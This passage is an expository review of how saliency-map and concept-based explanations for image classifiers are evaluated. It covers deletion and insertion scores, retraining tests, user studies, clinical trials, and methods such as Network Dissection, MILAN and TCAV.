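The worse heatmap gets a perfect insertion score for the first network and a perfect deletion score for the second. A heatmap with a serious omission can therefore still score perfectly on one of the two measures, depending on how the network combines its evidence.

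Petsiuk and colleagues compared four methods on ImageNet with ResNet-50:

| Method | Runs per image | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1, plus a backward pass | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Occlusion | 441 | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| LIME | 1,000 | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 8,000 | 0.108 | 0.727 |

RISE did best on both scores. However, both RISE and the deletion test darken parts of the image and average the class probabilities. The choice of cover also affected the scores. Petsiuk and colleagues started the insertion test from a blurred image, partly because this gave all methods higher scores, and used a constant colour for deletion because blurring small regions hardly lowered the probability.

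According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), spread-out maps score better on insertion because they reveal useful secondary information early, and this is why RISE's insertion scores are high. Sharper maps do better on deletion. The paper prefers deletion because its first steps stay close to the real image. This preference favours the paper's own attribution method, which does best on deletion, but the argument for staying close to real images is sound.

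### Retraining, or a better fill

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain") in 2019. It computes a heatmap for every training image, covers the highest-scoring pixels and trains a new network on the altered images. Because the new network is trained on covered images, its errors should come from missing information rather than from the cover being unfamiliar. A large loss of accuracy therefore counts in favour of the attribution method.

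Like Shah and colleagues' retraining test, ROAR examines a new network instead of the original one. Suppose a network uses only the left ear of each dog, and the heatmaps correctly highlight it. After ROAR covers the left ears, a new network can learn to use the right ears and may be just as accurate. The correct heatmaps would then score poorly. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, add that ROAR needs a lot of computation and can assess only a method as a whole, not an individual heatmap.

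ROAD, which Yao Rong and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps the original network and replaces each removed pixel with an estimate based on its neighbours, plus some noise. The altered image then looks more like a photograph than it would with black patches. But a good estimate can also restore the evidence that was removed. If a network recognises aeroplanes partly by blue sky, filling a gap in the sky with more blue will make that part of the sky seem unimportant.

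### Scores that disagree

If several scores measure faithfulness, they should agree about which heatmaps are faithful. Tomsett and colleagues tested this on one convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They compared four attribution methods, including gradient × input and SHAP, and added an edge detector, which doesn't use the network. For one score, they covered the highest-ranked pixels first. For another, they covered the lowest-ranked first, which should leave the output almost unchanged if the map is good. For a third, they covered single pixels and correlated their attributions with the change in output. They computed each score with two kinds of cover, the dataset's average colour and random colours.

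They borrowed their measures of reliability from psychological testing, with each image in the role of an examiner who ranks the attribution methods. Krippendorff's alpha measures how far these examiners agree:

$$
\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{expected}}}
$$

The numerator is the disagreement between the rankings for different images, and the denominator is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the experiment was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, whose consistently low rank had made the rankings seem more similar. An average score over 10,000 images is therefore weak evidence of which method will give the most faithful map for the next image.

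They also checked whether an image that was easy for one attribution method was easy for the others. Without the edge detector, the average correlation ranged from 0.13 for the single-pixel score to 0.67 for covering the highest-ranked pixels first. Different scores often gave conflicting results for the same maps. The correlation between the single-pixel and highest-first scores ranged from 0 to 0.34, depending on the attribution method. Even the highest-first score's results with two different covers were only moderately correlated (0.57 to 0.77). The top-ranked method also changed, from gradient × input with the average colour to SHAP with random colours.

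The edge detector was among the best methods when the lowest-ranked pixels were covered first, while gradient × input came last. Tomsett and colleagues' explanation is that an edge detector gives low values to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing those with the average colour destroys little information. Conversely, covering the pixels along an edge with the average colour changes the contrast but leaves an edge in place. The score therefore partly measures how well the cover hides different kinds of pattern.

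Tomsett and colleagues stress that they studied one network and one dataset, so their results show only that such scores can be unreliable. Still, a comparison of attribution methods is weak evidence if it reports one score and covers pixels in only one way.

### Methods that optimise the score

Unlike RISE, several methods from 2026 search directly for maps that score well. SEAMS, from *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026), is a form of the preservation game. It adjusts a mask to keep the network's output close to the original while showing as few pixels as possible. It fills the hidden pixels with a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the same image.

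Trędowicz and colleagues kept the top 10% of pixels and filled in the rest with ROAD's method. For a vision transformer, the average class probability was 74.2% with SEAMS and 56.4% with the best competing method. Testing with ROAD's fill gives better evidence than testing with SEAMS's own. The benchmark used about 6,000 runs and 49 seconds per image, but a search of only 50 steps reached 79.6% on the same kind of test. This may be because a longer search adapts the mask too closely to SEAMS's own fill, so some of the gain is lost with a different fill.

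The masks also differed between networks. Masks for a vision transformer and for the convolutional network ConvNeXt-Tiny overlapped in only 13% of the area they covered together, compared with about 60% for repeated searches on a single network. SEAMS therefore doesn't simply outline the object, although even a single network has more than one sufficient set of pixels.

*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to produce heatmaps that minimise the deletion score minus the insertion score. Ranking pixels is a problem for gradient descent because a small change in attribution either leaves the order the same or changes it abruptly, so the method replaces the ranking with a smooth approximation. After training, the network produces a heatmap for a vision transformer in 0.016 seconds. Its deletion score is 0.138 and its insertion score 0.611,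 compared with 0.286 and 0.498 for Grad-CAM. Three more optimisation steps on the image being explained improve the network's scores to 0.122 and 0.649.

During training, Schinagl and colleagues rank blocks of at least 8 × 8 pixels, because a network that ranked single pixels could learn to exploit weaknesses of the classifier. A map's score can therefore improve without the map becoming a better explanation. They acknowledge that deletion and insertion scores are only proxies for the quality of an explanation and depend on what is used to cover the pixels.

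Gu and colleagues improve the starting point of a greedy search. An ordinary greedy search divides the image into 64 regions and repeatedly adds the one that raises the class probability most, which takes about 4,080 network runs per image. It can miss regions that are useful only together, such as two ears. Their method TRACE tries random sets with a fixed number of regions, keeps the best and draws new sets that resemble them. A simpler method, CoPAIR, tests large areas singly and in pairs.

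Starting from TRACE, the greedy search improved the insertion score for correctly classified images on ResNet-101 from 0.841 to 0.848, but worsened the deletion score from 0.130 to 0.142. The search maximised only sufficiency, and the regions that best preserve an output are not always the ones whose removal reduces it most.

A high score means that covering these pixels in this order, with this fill, quickly lowers the probability the network assigns to the class. If the method searched for such an order, though, a high score mainly shows that the search worked. A deletion curve looks the same whether the probability falls because a cover removes a dog's ears or because it adds a misleading pattern, like the swirls on the cup.

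Testing a mask with a different fill from the one used to learn it helps to expose patterns that work only with the original fill, since these should fail with the new one. Fong and Vedaldi learned masks using blur, simplified them, and applied them to 5,000 images with blur, noise and a constant colour. The class probability fell quickly with all three. Another option is to plant a cue in the training images, so that the correct answer is known before anyone computes a heatmap.

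Evidence for an explanation can also come from other images. In a photograph that a network classified as "chocolate sauce", Fong and Vedaldi's mask covered a spoon and not the jar of sauce. They blurred each object separately and confirmed that the spoon mattered more. They then looked at other ImageNet photographs of chocolate sauce, which seemed to contain more spoons than jars.

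## Whether heatmaps help people find out what a network relies on

Deletion and insertion scores test a heatmap against the network, but they don't measure whether it helps the person looking at it. People use heatmaps to find out whether a network relies on a spurious cue, such as a watermark, or to predict what it will do with the next image. At least once, heatmaps exposed a spurious cue that nobody had noticed.

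### A horse and a copyright tag

Machine learning researchers call it "Clever Hans" behaviour when a program solves its task with an unintended cue, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024). The name comes from a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading the answers from his questioners' faces, and failed when he couldn't see them.

The best-known example also involves horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that takes a weighted sum of hand-engineered features. The two had almost the same average precision for horses (81.6%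 and 80.5%), a measure that is high when the top-scoring images contain horses.

Heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the horse and its rider for the convolutional network, but the bottom left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. That corner contained a small copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and the people who assembled the collection had missed it. The test photographs had the tags too, so relying on them improved the classifier's test results.

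Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested what the heatmaps suggested by editing images. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the convolutional network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse.

The convolutional network also had a shortcut, which Lapuschkin and colleagues missed when they looked through its heatmaps for all 20 classes. The network needed square images, so their software filled the missing strips by repeating the border pixels. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network learned to treat as evidence for "aeroplane". The researchers noticed the strips only when they used a program to sort the heatmaps of each class into groups of similar ones. Filling the strips in another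 way then strongly changed the network's output. For the Fisher vector classifier's horses, the same program had found four groups: horses with riders, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and hurdles and other surroundings of riding events.

The copyright tag was an easy cue to identify once a heatmap highlighted it, because it was small, separate from the horse, and familiar to everyone. The researchers could also remove it without altering the horse. A pattern in an animal's fur meets few of these conditions.

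### Planted patterns and removable parts

A success like this doesn't show how many other cues people have missed. To measure that, researchers build networks that rely on known cues.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, retrained a ResNet-50 to respond to planted patterns. For example, a smiley face anywhere in an image made the network answer "bullfrog". Only one training image in 3,000 contained a given kind of planted pattern, but each of the four small pictures they planted worked on at least 85% of the images it was meant for. They then applied 16 attribution methods to 100 images with a planted picture and measured each heatmap's average distance from the map they treated as correct, which had the value 1 on the picture and 0 everywhere else.

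Most methods usually did better than an edge detector, but most almost never did better than a blank map, which is 0 everywhere. Only occlusion frequently did better than the blank map.

The comparison with a blank map sounds damning, but it is partly a product of the way distance works. The planted picture measured 64 × 64 pixels in an image of 224 × 224, so it covered about 8% of the area, and a blank map is already correct on the other 92%. Here are three invented maps:

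| Map | Value on the planted picture | Value elsewhere | Average distance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0.082 | undefined |
| Bright picture, faint background | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.133 | 1 |
| A single bright pixel | 1 at one pixel, otherwise 0 | 0 | just under 0.082 | 0.015 |

Anyone would notice the planted picture in the second map, because it is five times as bright as its surroundings, yet this map scores worse by distance than a blank one. The third map is practically useless but scores better than the blank one. Casper and colleagues mention both problems. They add that a map can be informative without covering the whole planted picture, because the network might respond only to the curve of the smile.

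In a later version of the paper, they used correlation instead of distance. Occlusion was again the most successful method and the only one that consistently beat the edge detector. Five others, including vanilla gradient and LIME, were somewhat better than the edge detector on average. The blank map had therefore made the methods look worse than they were, but most still did poorly under the new measure. Occlusion may have had an advantage because a sliding square is well suited to finding a square patch. Casper and colleagues note that it works poorly for very small features, very large ones and sets of features.

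Real objects have several parts that matter at once. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, therefore generated pictures of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. To remove a part, they redrew the bird without it. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the test avoids unfamiliar inputs like the grey patches that complicate other removal tests.

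Of the 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods compared, a BagNet, which adds up scores for small patches, had the highest overall score. Among methods that work with any network, Integrated Gradients did best on average, while Grad-CAM and RISE tended to miss parts, perhaps because their maps are coarse and the parts are small. The ranking of the methods also changed from one network to another.

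The methods were fairly good at finding the important parts, but all were weak at ranking them by importance. Hesse and colleagues had determined the correct ranking by removing one part at a time and measuring how far the class score fell. As they acknowledge, this treats each part's contribution as separate, so, like occlusion, it underrates parts that can replace each other. Some of the ranking errors may therefore come from the test rather than the methods. Hesse and colleagues also suggest that a single number for each part may be too simple to describe what a network does.

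### Cues that nobody suspects

In these tests, the researchers knew what to look for and had images that contained it, but a hospital that buys a network may have neither advantage.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added one of three cues to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as flawed if adding the cue to other images switched more than 85% of them to that class, and as sound if each of the three cues switched fewer than 10%.

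They compared maps using structural similarity, a measure of how alike two pictures look. They regarded values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are results for networks that estimate the age of bones in the hand:

| Comparison | Vanilla gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed network's map and the correct map, tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
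| Flawed network's map and the correct map, blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Sound and flawed networks' maps, images with the tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Sound and flawed networks' maps, images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps located the tag reasonably well but failed on the blur. When an image contained the tag, they also often highlighted it for the sound network, which ignored it. Guided backpropagation was best at highlighting the tag for the flawed network but also most prone to these false alarms, as one would expect from a method that partly copies the image.

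The last row of the table concerns a user who has no images with the cue. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the problem in that case. The number for guided backpropagation supports this, because the two networks' maps looked very similar. For the other three methods the maps differed considerably, so comparing them could in principle reveal the problem. But a user normally has only one of the two networks, and separately trained networks can have different maps for many harmless reasons. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues, and it proposes a way to compare this ability across types of explanation.

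Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues but not the other. Participants who saw no explanation gave the flawed network a median rating of 4 in both groups. With SmoothGrad maps, the median was 3 in both groups, while the sound network received a 4. The maps therefore lowered people's opinion of the flawed network, but not enough for them to reject it.

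Only the combination of a warning and TCAV led to a median of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user supplies through example images, so users have to think of the hospital tag before they can test for it.

Adebayo and colleagues advise computing heatmaps on images that contain the suspected cue, and for the class that goes with it. Heatmaps revealed the horse tag even though nobody had suspected it, but the tagged photographs were already in the collection and the tag was clearly visible. If the horse photographs had differed from the rest by a slight blur, the researchers might have learned nothing from the same heatmaps.

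### Predicting what the network will do

A person who understands what a network relies on should be able to predict its output for new images. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 64 people with a technical background. They predicted whether a VGG-16 network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, they could study 12 similar ones and the network's results for them. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps for the 12 examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, but nobody saw a heatmap for the photograph whose result they had to predict.

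People predicted the network's output correctly in 60.7% of cases with heatmaps and 55.1% without them, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Both groups did worse than someone who always predicted that the network would detect the animal. That person would have been right 71% of the time, because the network detected the animal, rightly or wrongly, in 10 of the 14 photographs.

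The heatmaps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked participants which features they thought the network was sensitive to. Features that a heatmap could highlight, such as ears, legs or fur, made up 83.9% of those named by people who had seen heatmaps and 54.6% of those named by the others. People with heatmaps mentioned the legs, tail and outline of horses more often, and the background and colour less often. This isn't necessarily an improvement, because a network can depend on the contrast or brightness of a whole photograph. These have no location to highlight, and heatmaps may draw attention away from them.

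People were particularly bad at predicting mistakes. Across all groups, they were right about 79.4% of the photographs in which the network correctly detected the animal, but only 46.9% of those in which it detected an animal that wasn't there and 36.7% of those in which it missed one. Heatmaps for missed animals are hard to learn from because they highlight very little, and they can't show which evidence would have been enough for the network to detect the animal.

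Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) found in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that heatmaps suit some tasks better than others. They recruited 1,150 people online for three experiments and analysed the answers of about 240 in each. In each of three sessions, participants saw five images with the network's predictions and then predicted its output for seven new images. Some also saw heatmaps with the first five images, but never with the new ones. One group saw maps unrelated to the network, to check whether any picture at all would make people pay more attention.

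The first network distinguished huskies from wolves, and its training images had taught it to use the background, such as snow or grass. The second distinguished two families of plants by their leaves, which are hard for non-experts to tell apart. The third was a ResNet-50 that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Here is the percentage of correct predictions in the last session:

| Map shown with the examples | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
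|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Unrelated to the network | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Vanilla gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |

Over all three sessions, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the huskies and wolves. Vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped with the leaves, though the effect was smaller. No method helped with the foxes.

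Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps were more useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked less alike. Snow and grass are easy to tell apart, so a map that highlights the background shows people what the network relies on. A map that highlights the ears of both kinds of fox doesn't show how the ears differ. Colin and colleagues suggest that attribution methods fail here because they show which region matters but not what about it matters. Low faithfulness, as measured by deletion scores, didn't explain the failure, since the methods with the best scores were, if anything, slightly less useful to people. The complexity of the maps didn't explain it either.

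The data fit this explanation but don't prove it. The three experiments also differed in the network, the subject and how much people already knew about the subject, and any of these could have made the fox experiment harder. A stronger test would vary only the similarity of the highlighted regions.

Other user studies have had broadly similar results. HIVE, a 2022 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues with nearly 1,000 participants, tested Grad-CAM, BagNets and two methods that compare parts of an image with stored examples. It found that explanations made people trust predictions even when these were wrong, and didn't help them tell right predictions from wrong ones. In 2024, Romy Müller reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps. The maps sometimes improved people's performance, but often had no effect or even made it worse. They helped less often when people had to judge the image than when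 they had to judge the AI system, and the choice of attribution method mattered surprisingly little.

### Agreement with experts' outlines

User studies are slow and expensive, so researchers in medicine often ask experts to outline signs of disease in an image and measure how well a heatmap matches the outlines. Adriel Saporta and colleagues tested seven attribution methods this way on chest X-rays in 2022. Grad-CAM generally matched the outlines best, but all seven did worse than a human expert, especially when the diseased area was small or had a complicated shape.

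Ayhan, Kümmerle and colleagues (2021) compared heatmaps with outlines for two eye diseases in *Clinical Validation of Saliency Maps for Understanding Deep Neural Networks in Ophthalmology*. Guided backpropagation performed consistently well, and they recommend it as a starting point for retinal images. This is the method whose maps barely changed for a different class or when the final layers had random weights. Both findings can be true because many signs of diabetic retinopathy are small spots that stand out from the retina, so a method that copies sharp details from the image will tend to mark them whether or not the network used them.

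A heatmap's agreement with experts' outlines measures plausibility. It also measures faithfulness if the network relies on the same evidence as the experts, but whether it does is usually what people want to find out. The heatmaps that exposed the copyright tag would have matched an outline of the horse very poorly, and a correct map for a network that recognises trains by the tracks would match an outline of the train poorly too. A low score may mean that the network uses other evidence, that the method is inaccurate, or that the map is too coarse for a small lesion.

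The score also depends on the details of the test. Djoumessi and colleagues trained a BagNet to detect diabetic retinopathy and compared it with guided backpropagation, partly because that method had done well in the earlier study. They used an Indian collection of retinal images whose lesion outlines Ayhan and colleagues had also used. Only 14% of the regions that guided backpropagation marked contained a lesion, compared with 80% for the BagNet. The two studies used different networks and scoring, so their results don't contradict each other, but they make it hard to say how good guided backpropagation is in general.

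For a BagNet, agreement with experts is more informative, because the heatmap is part of the network's calculation. If the highest-scoring patches contain lesions, that is good evidence that the network relies on something in or right beside the lesions.

### Six ophthalmologists and a BagNet

Djoumessi and colleagues also tested whether marked regions help doctors. Six ophthalmologists judged whether photographs of the retina showed any sign of diabetic retinopathy. They did this without help, then with the BagNet's prediction and confidence, and in a third task with the prediction, confidence and up to 12 boxes around the highest-scoring patches. Each task had 60 images, divided equally among healthy eyes, mild disease and moderate disease.

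| | Unaided | With prediction | With prediction and marked regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all images | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Correct, healthy eyes | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Correct, mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Average time per image | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |

Most of the doctors' gain in accuracy came from seeing the network's prediction. Djoumessi and colleagues had selected the images so that the network was right about exactly 75% of them, so a doctor who copied every prediction would have done about as well as the doctors did with the prediction alone. The marked regions added little overall. For mild disease, doctors improved significantly over unaided work only when they also saw the regions, but the difference between the prediction with and without the regions wasn't significant (p = 0.13).

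The clearest benefit of the regions was that doctors needed about a quarter less time with them, while the prediction alone saved no time. This makes sense for a disease whose early signs are tiny, because a box shows the doctor where to zoom in.

The trial was small, and three of the six ophthalmologists were co-authors. Colin and colleagues showed some participants unrelated maps, but this trial had no comparable group that saw boxes from another method or in random places, so it isn't clear how much of the saving depends on the boxes being accurate. When the network's prediction was wrong, neither form of help made the doctors significantly better or worse, which is reassuring but based on only 15 images per task.

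The trial measured how well doctors judged eyes, not how well they understood the network. Djoumessi and colleagues came closer to testing that understanding when they showed two clinicians 30 images that the network had confidently but wrongly classified as diseased. The marked patches usually contained anomalies typical of the disease, such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels), but too few or too mild for a diagnosis. The clinicians could name the likely evidence because they had learned words for it in their training, but a network that responded to any small dark red dot could have marked the same places.

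## Naming what a network has detected

Suppose a heatmap highlights a bird's beak. The network may have responded to the beak's curve, its yellow colour, its gloss or the presence of a beak, and the heatmap would look the same in each case. Choosing between these descriptions requires evidence about the network's internal responses or its behaviour on other images. Several methods can be used to collect such evidence and express it in words.

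### How viewers fill the gap

Without that evidence, the person looking at the heatmap has to guess. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects that heatmaps show which part of an image a network uses but not what it does with that part. Her two heatmaps for one photograph of a dog look essentially the same, though one shows the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". Rudin complains that many researchers show only the map for the correct class, which can make both the explanation and the network look better than they are.

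Only some methods produce matching maps for different classes. Class activation maps, for example, differed for "dome" and "palace". But Rudin's main objection applies even to a map that is specific to one class. Rudin also argues that no explanation can be completely faithful, because a completely faithful one would equal the original model and make that model unnecessary. This argument applies best to methods such as LIME, which fit a second, simpler model. It doesn't apply to a gradient, which is an exact property of the network.

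*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem the interpretability gap. Suppose a network diagnoses melanoma and the heatmap highlights the lower left of the mole. A dermatologist who finds a known sign of melanoma there will assume that the network used it. If there is no such sign, the dermatologist cannot tell what the network used. If the area contains both a sign of melanoma and a surgical ink mark, either could be the reason for the diagnosis.

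The first case is the most deceptive because the guess feels like a confirmation. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues raised similar concerns about medical AI in 2021 and, according to Chanda and colleagues, recommended thorough testing on data from inside and outside the original source instead of relying on explanations. The horse photographs show why outside data matter, since the test photographs came from the same collection and had copyright tags too. Chanda and colleagues agree about testing but think that doctors also need explanations that close the gap. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) also replies to the critics.

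Experiments show that the guess affects people's judgement. According to Romy Müller's review, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), people tend to infer that an AI system is right when its heatmap highlights an informative area. Researchers make similar mistakes. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), which surveys heatmaps for game-playing programs, quotes an interpretation in which the program noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy. A useful description has to predict something that might turn out to be false, and it is unclear what observation could refute this one.

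### Matching units to labelled concepts

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced guesses about what single units detect with a measurement. A unit is one filter together with its feature map. They merged several image collections into one, called Broden, whose labels mark objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours. Their method compares each unit with 1,197 of the labelled concepts.

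The method first finds the response that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection. It then enlarges each feature map to the size of the labelled image and counts pixels above this threshold as active. Let $M_k(x)$ be the active pixels of unit k in image x, and $L_c(x)$ the pixels with the label c. The score is the size of their overlap divided by the size of the area that they cover together:

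$$
\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}
$$

If a unit is active on 40 pixels, the label "beak" covers 60 pixels, and 20 pixels are in both groups, the score is 20 / (40 + 60 − 20) = 0.25. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector if its score exceeds 0.04, and they give it the label with the highest score.

This threshold is lenient, because two areas of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their pixels. But a much stricter threshold would exclude large concepts. If a concept covered 5% of the pixels and every active pixel lay inside it, the score would be only 0.5 / 5 = 0.1. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not how the networks rank.

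They also asked people whether the labels fitted the image patches that activated each unit most strongly. Among the units that people could interpret in an AlexNet trained on scenes, the share of labels that fitted rose from 37% in the first layer to 71% in the fifth. For labels written by people, the figures were 82% and 91%. The 37% is low partly because the list of concepts has few words for simple colour patterns and textures. A unit that responds to something missing from the list scores poorly, even if a person could easily name it.

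In another experiment, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of the fifth layer, so that each new unit was a weighted sum of the old ones. A matching change to the next layer keeps the network's output the same. After the rotation, the layer's units detected 80% fewer distinct concepts. Nameable features therefore line up with single units more often than they would by chance, even though some units are polysemantic. The experiment also confirms that a network can be just as accurate with far fewer nameable units.

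The labels can still be misleading. The program labeled one unit in the fourth layer "crosswalk", while a person labeled it "horizontal lines". A pedestrian crossing consists of parallel lines, so both labels can fit the same pixels. Overlap measures only location, so a unit that responds to yellow could overlap with beaks as much as one that responds to their curve. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) adds that overlap doesn't show whether the unit plays the part that its label suggests. Testing that would require removing the unit and seeing what the network does worse without it.

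### Descriptions in free text

A fixed list has no entry for "grass near animals". *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) reports a unit that responds to exactly that, and not to grass without animals nearby. The paper introduces MILAN, a program that writes a phrase for each unit. MILAN represents a unit by the 15 images that activate it most strongly, with the active regions marked. It then looks for a phrase d that people would be likely to use for these regions E but unlikely to use for units in general:

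$$
\text{score}(d) = \log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)
$$

An image-captioning model estimates the first probability and a language model the second. With λ = 1, this is the pointwise mutual information between the phrase and the regions. MILAN uses λ = 0.2, because higher values penalise ordinary words such as "the" too heavily, and it chooses from up to 50 likely phrases. Here is how it would choose between two phrases with invented probabilities:

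| Phrase | $p(d \mid E)$ | $p(d)$ | Score with λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "animals" | 0.20 | 0.10 | −1.15 |
| "grass near animals" | 0.08 | 0.0005 | −1.01 |

An ordinary captioning program would choose "animals", the more probable phrase. MILAN chooses the more specific one.

MILAN's training data consists of people's descriptions of about 20,000 units in seven networks, with three people describing each unit. To test MILAN on a network it was not trained on, the researchers compared its phrases with people's descriptions using BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning on which identical texts score 1. MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38 on four networks, which is better than Network Dissection's 0.21 to 0.25 but far from full agreement. MILAN called brass instruments noodle dishes, gave some units vague labels such as "similar color patterns", and described a unit for dog faces and cupcakes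 without mentioning the cupcakes.

### Directions for concepts that the user supplies

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, which Adebayo and colleagues tried on the flawed dog breed classifier. To define "striped", the user collects pictures of striped things and random pictures. In some of the experiments, about 30 pictures from a search engine were enough. The method records how one layer responds to each picture and trains a linear classifier on these responses to separate the two groups. The concept activation vector $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped pictures.

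The method then computes how fast the class score rises when the layer's responses move slightly in this direction. If $f(x)$ stands for the layer's responses to image x, and $h_c$ calculates the score for class c from those responses, this directional derivative is

$$
D_c(x) = \nabla h_c\big(f(x)\big) \cdot v
$$

In a layer with two units, the direction for "striped" might be (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient of the zebra score (2, −1). The derivative of the score along that direction is then 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" raises the score for "zebra". The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive derivative, so only the sign of each derivative matters. Derivatives of 0.4, 0.1, 0.02 and −3 for four photographs would give a score of 0.75, although their average is −0.62.

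Any collection of pictures, even a random one, produces some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and reject concepts whose scores don't differ significantly from 0.5. The concepts that passed include "red", which influenced the classification of fire engines, and "Siberian husky", which influenced that of dogsleds. In another experiment, the researchers knew roughly how much the networks relied on each of two concepts. TCAV's scores closely matched this reliance, while people who saw saliency maps identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing.

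TCAV can identify what the evidence is, but only if the user thinks of the concept first. Its names also depend on the example pictures. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" direction, the top three were pinstripes, so the direction may have represented suits and ties more than a profession. TCAV can also miss stripes that have already raised a response to its maximum, because it uses a gradient.

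Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, automate the choice of concepts. A language-based procedure suggests attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation program finds them in the class's images. ConEx computes a direction for each attribute from the difference between average responses, and shows where in an image the attribute contributes to the prediction. It weights the attribute by the relative fall in the class probability when its region is set to zero:

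$$
w = \frac{p_c(x) - p_c(x \text{ without the attribute})}{p_c(x)}
$$

Elisha and colleagues report better results than earlier heatmap and concept methods on several tests, including FunnyBirds. But their method favours attributes that occur often and lie on the object. They suggest that human-aligned concepts may keep incidental background artefacts out of explanations, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to find such artefacts. A procedure that produces "mane" and "hooves" for horses would probably never produce "copyright tag", and if it did, the tag's position in the corner would count against it. Setting the region of a yellow beak to zero also removes the beak's curve and gloss, so the resulting weight doesn't show that the colour mattered.

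### One internal feature at a time

An ordinary heatmap sums the contributions of all the network's features. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) separates these contributions. The method runs relevance propagation down to a chosen layer, keeps the relevance of one feature map there, sets the rest to zero and continues to the pixels.

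Suppose three feature maps carry relevances of 6, 3 and 1 for a bird. The method can draw one heatmap for each, and with fixed redistribution shares the three add up to the ordinary heatmap. The first might follow the edge of the beak and the second might fill its surface, which is a useful hint about shape and colour. The features still have to be named, and *CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) lists this as a weakness of the method. The heatmaps also share any faults of the relevance rule that produced them.

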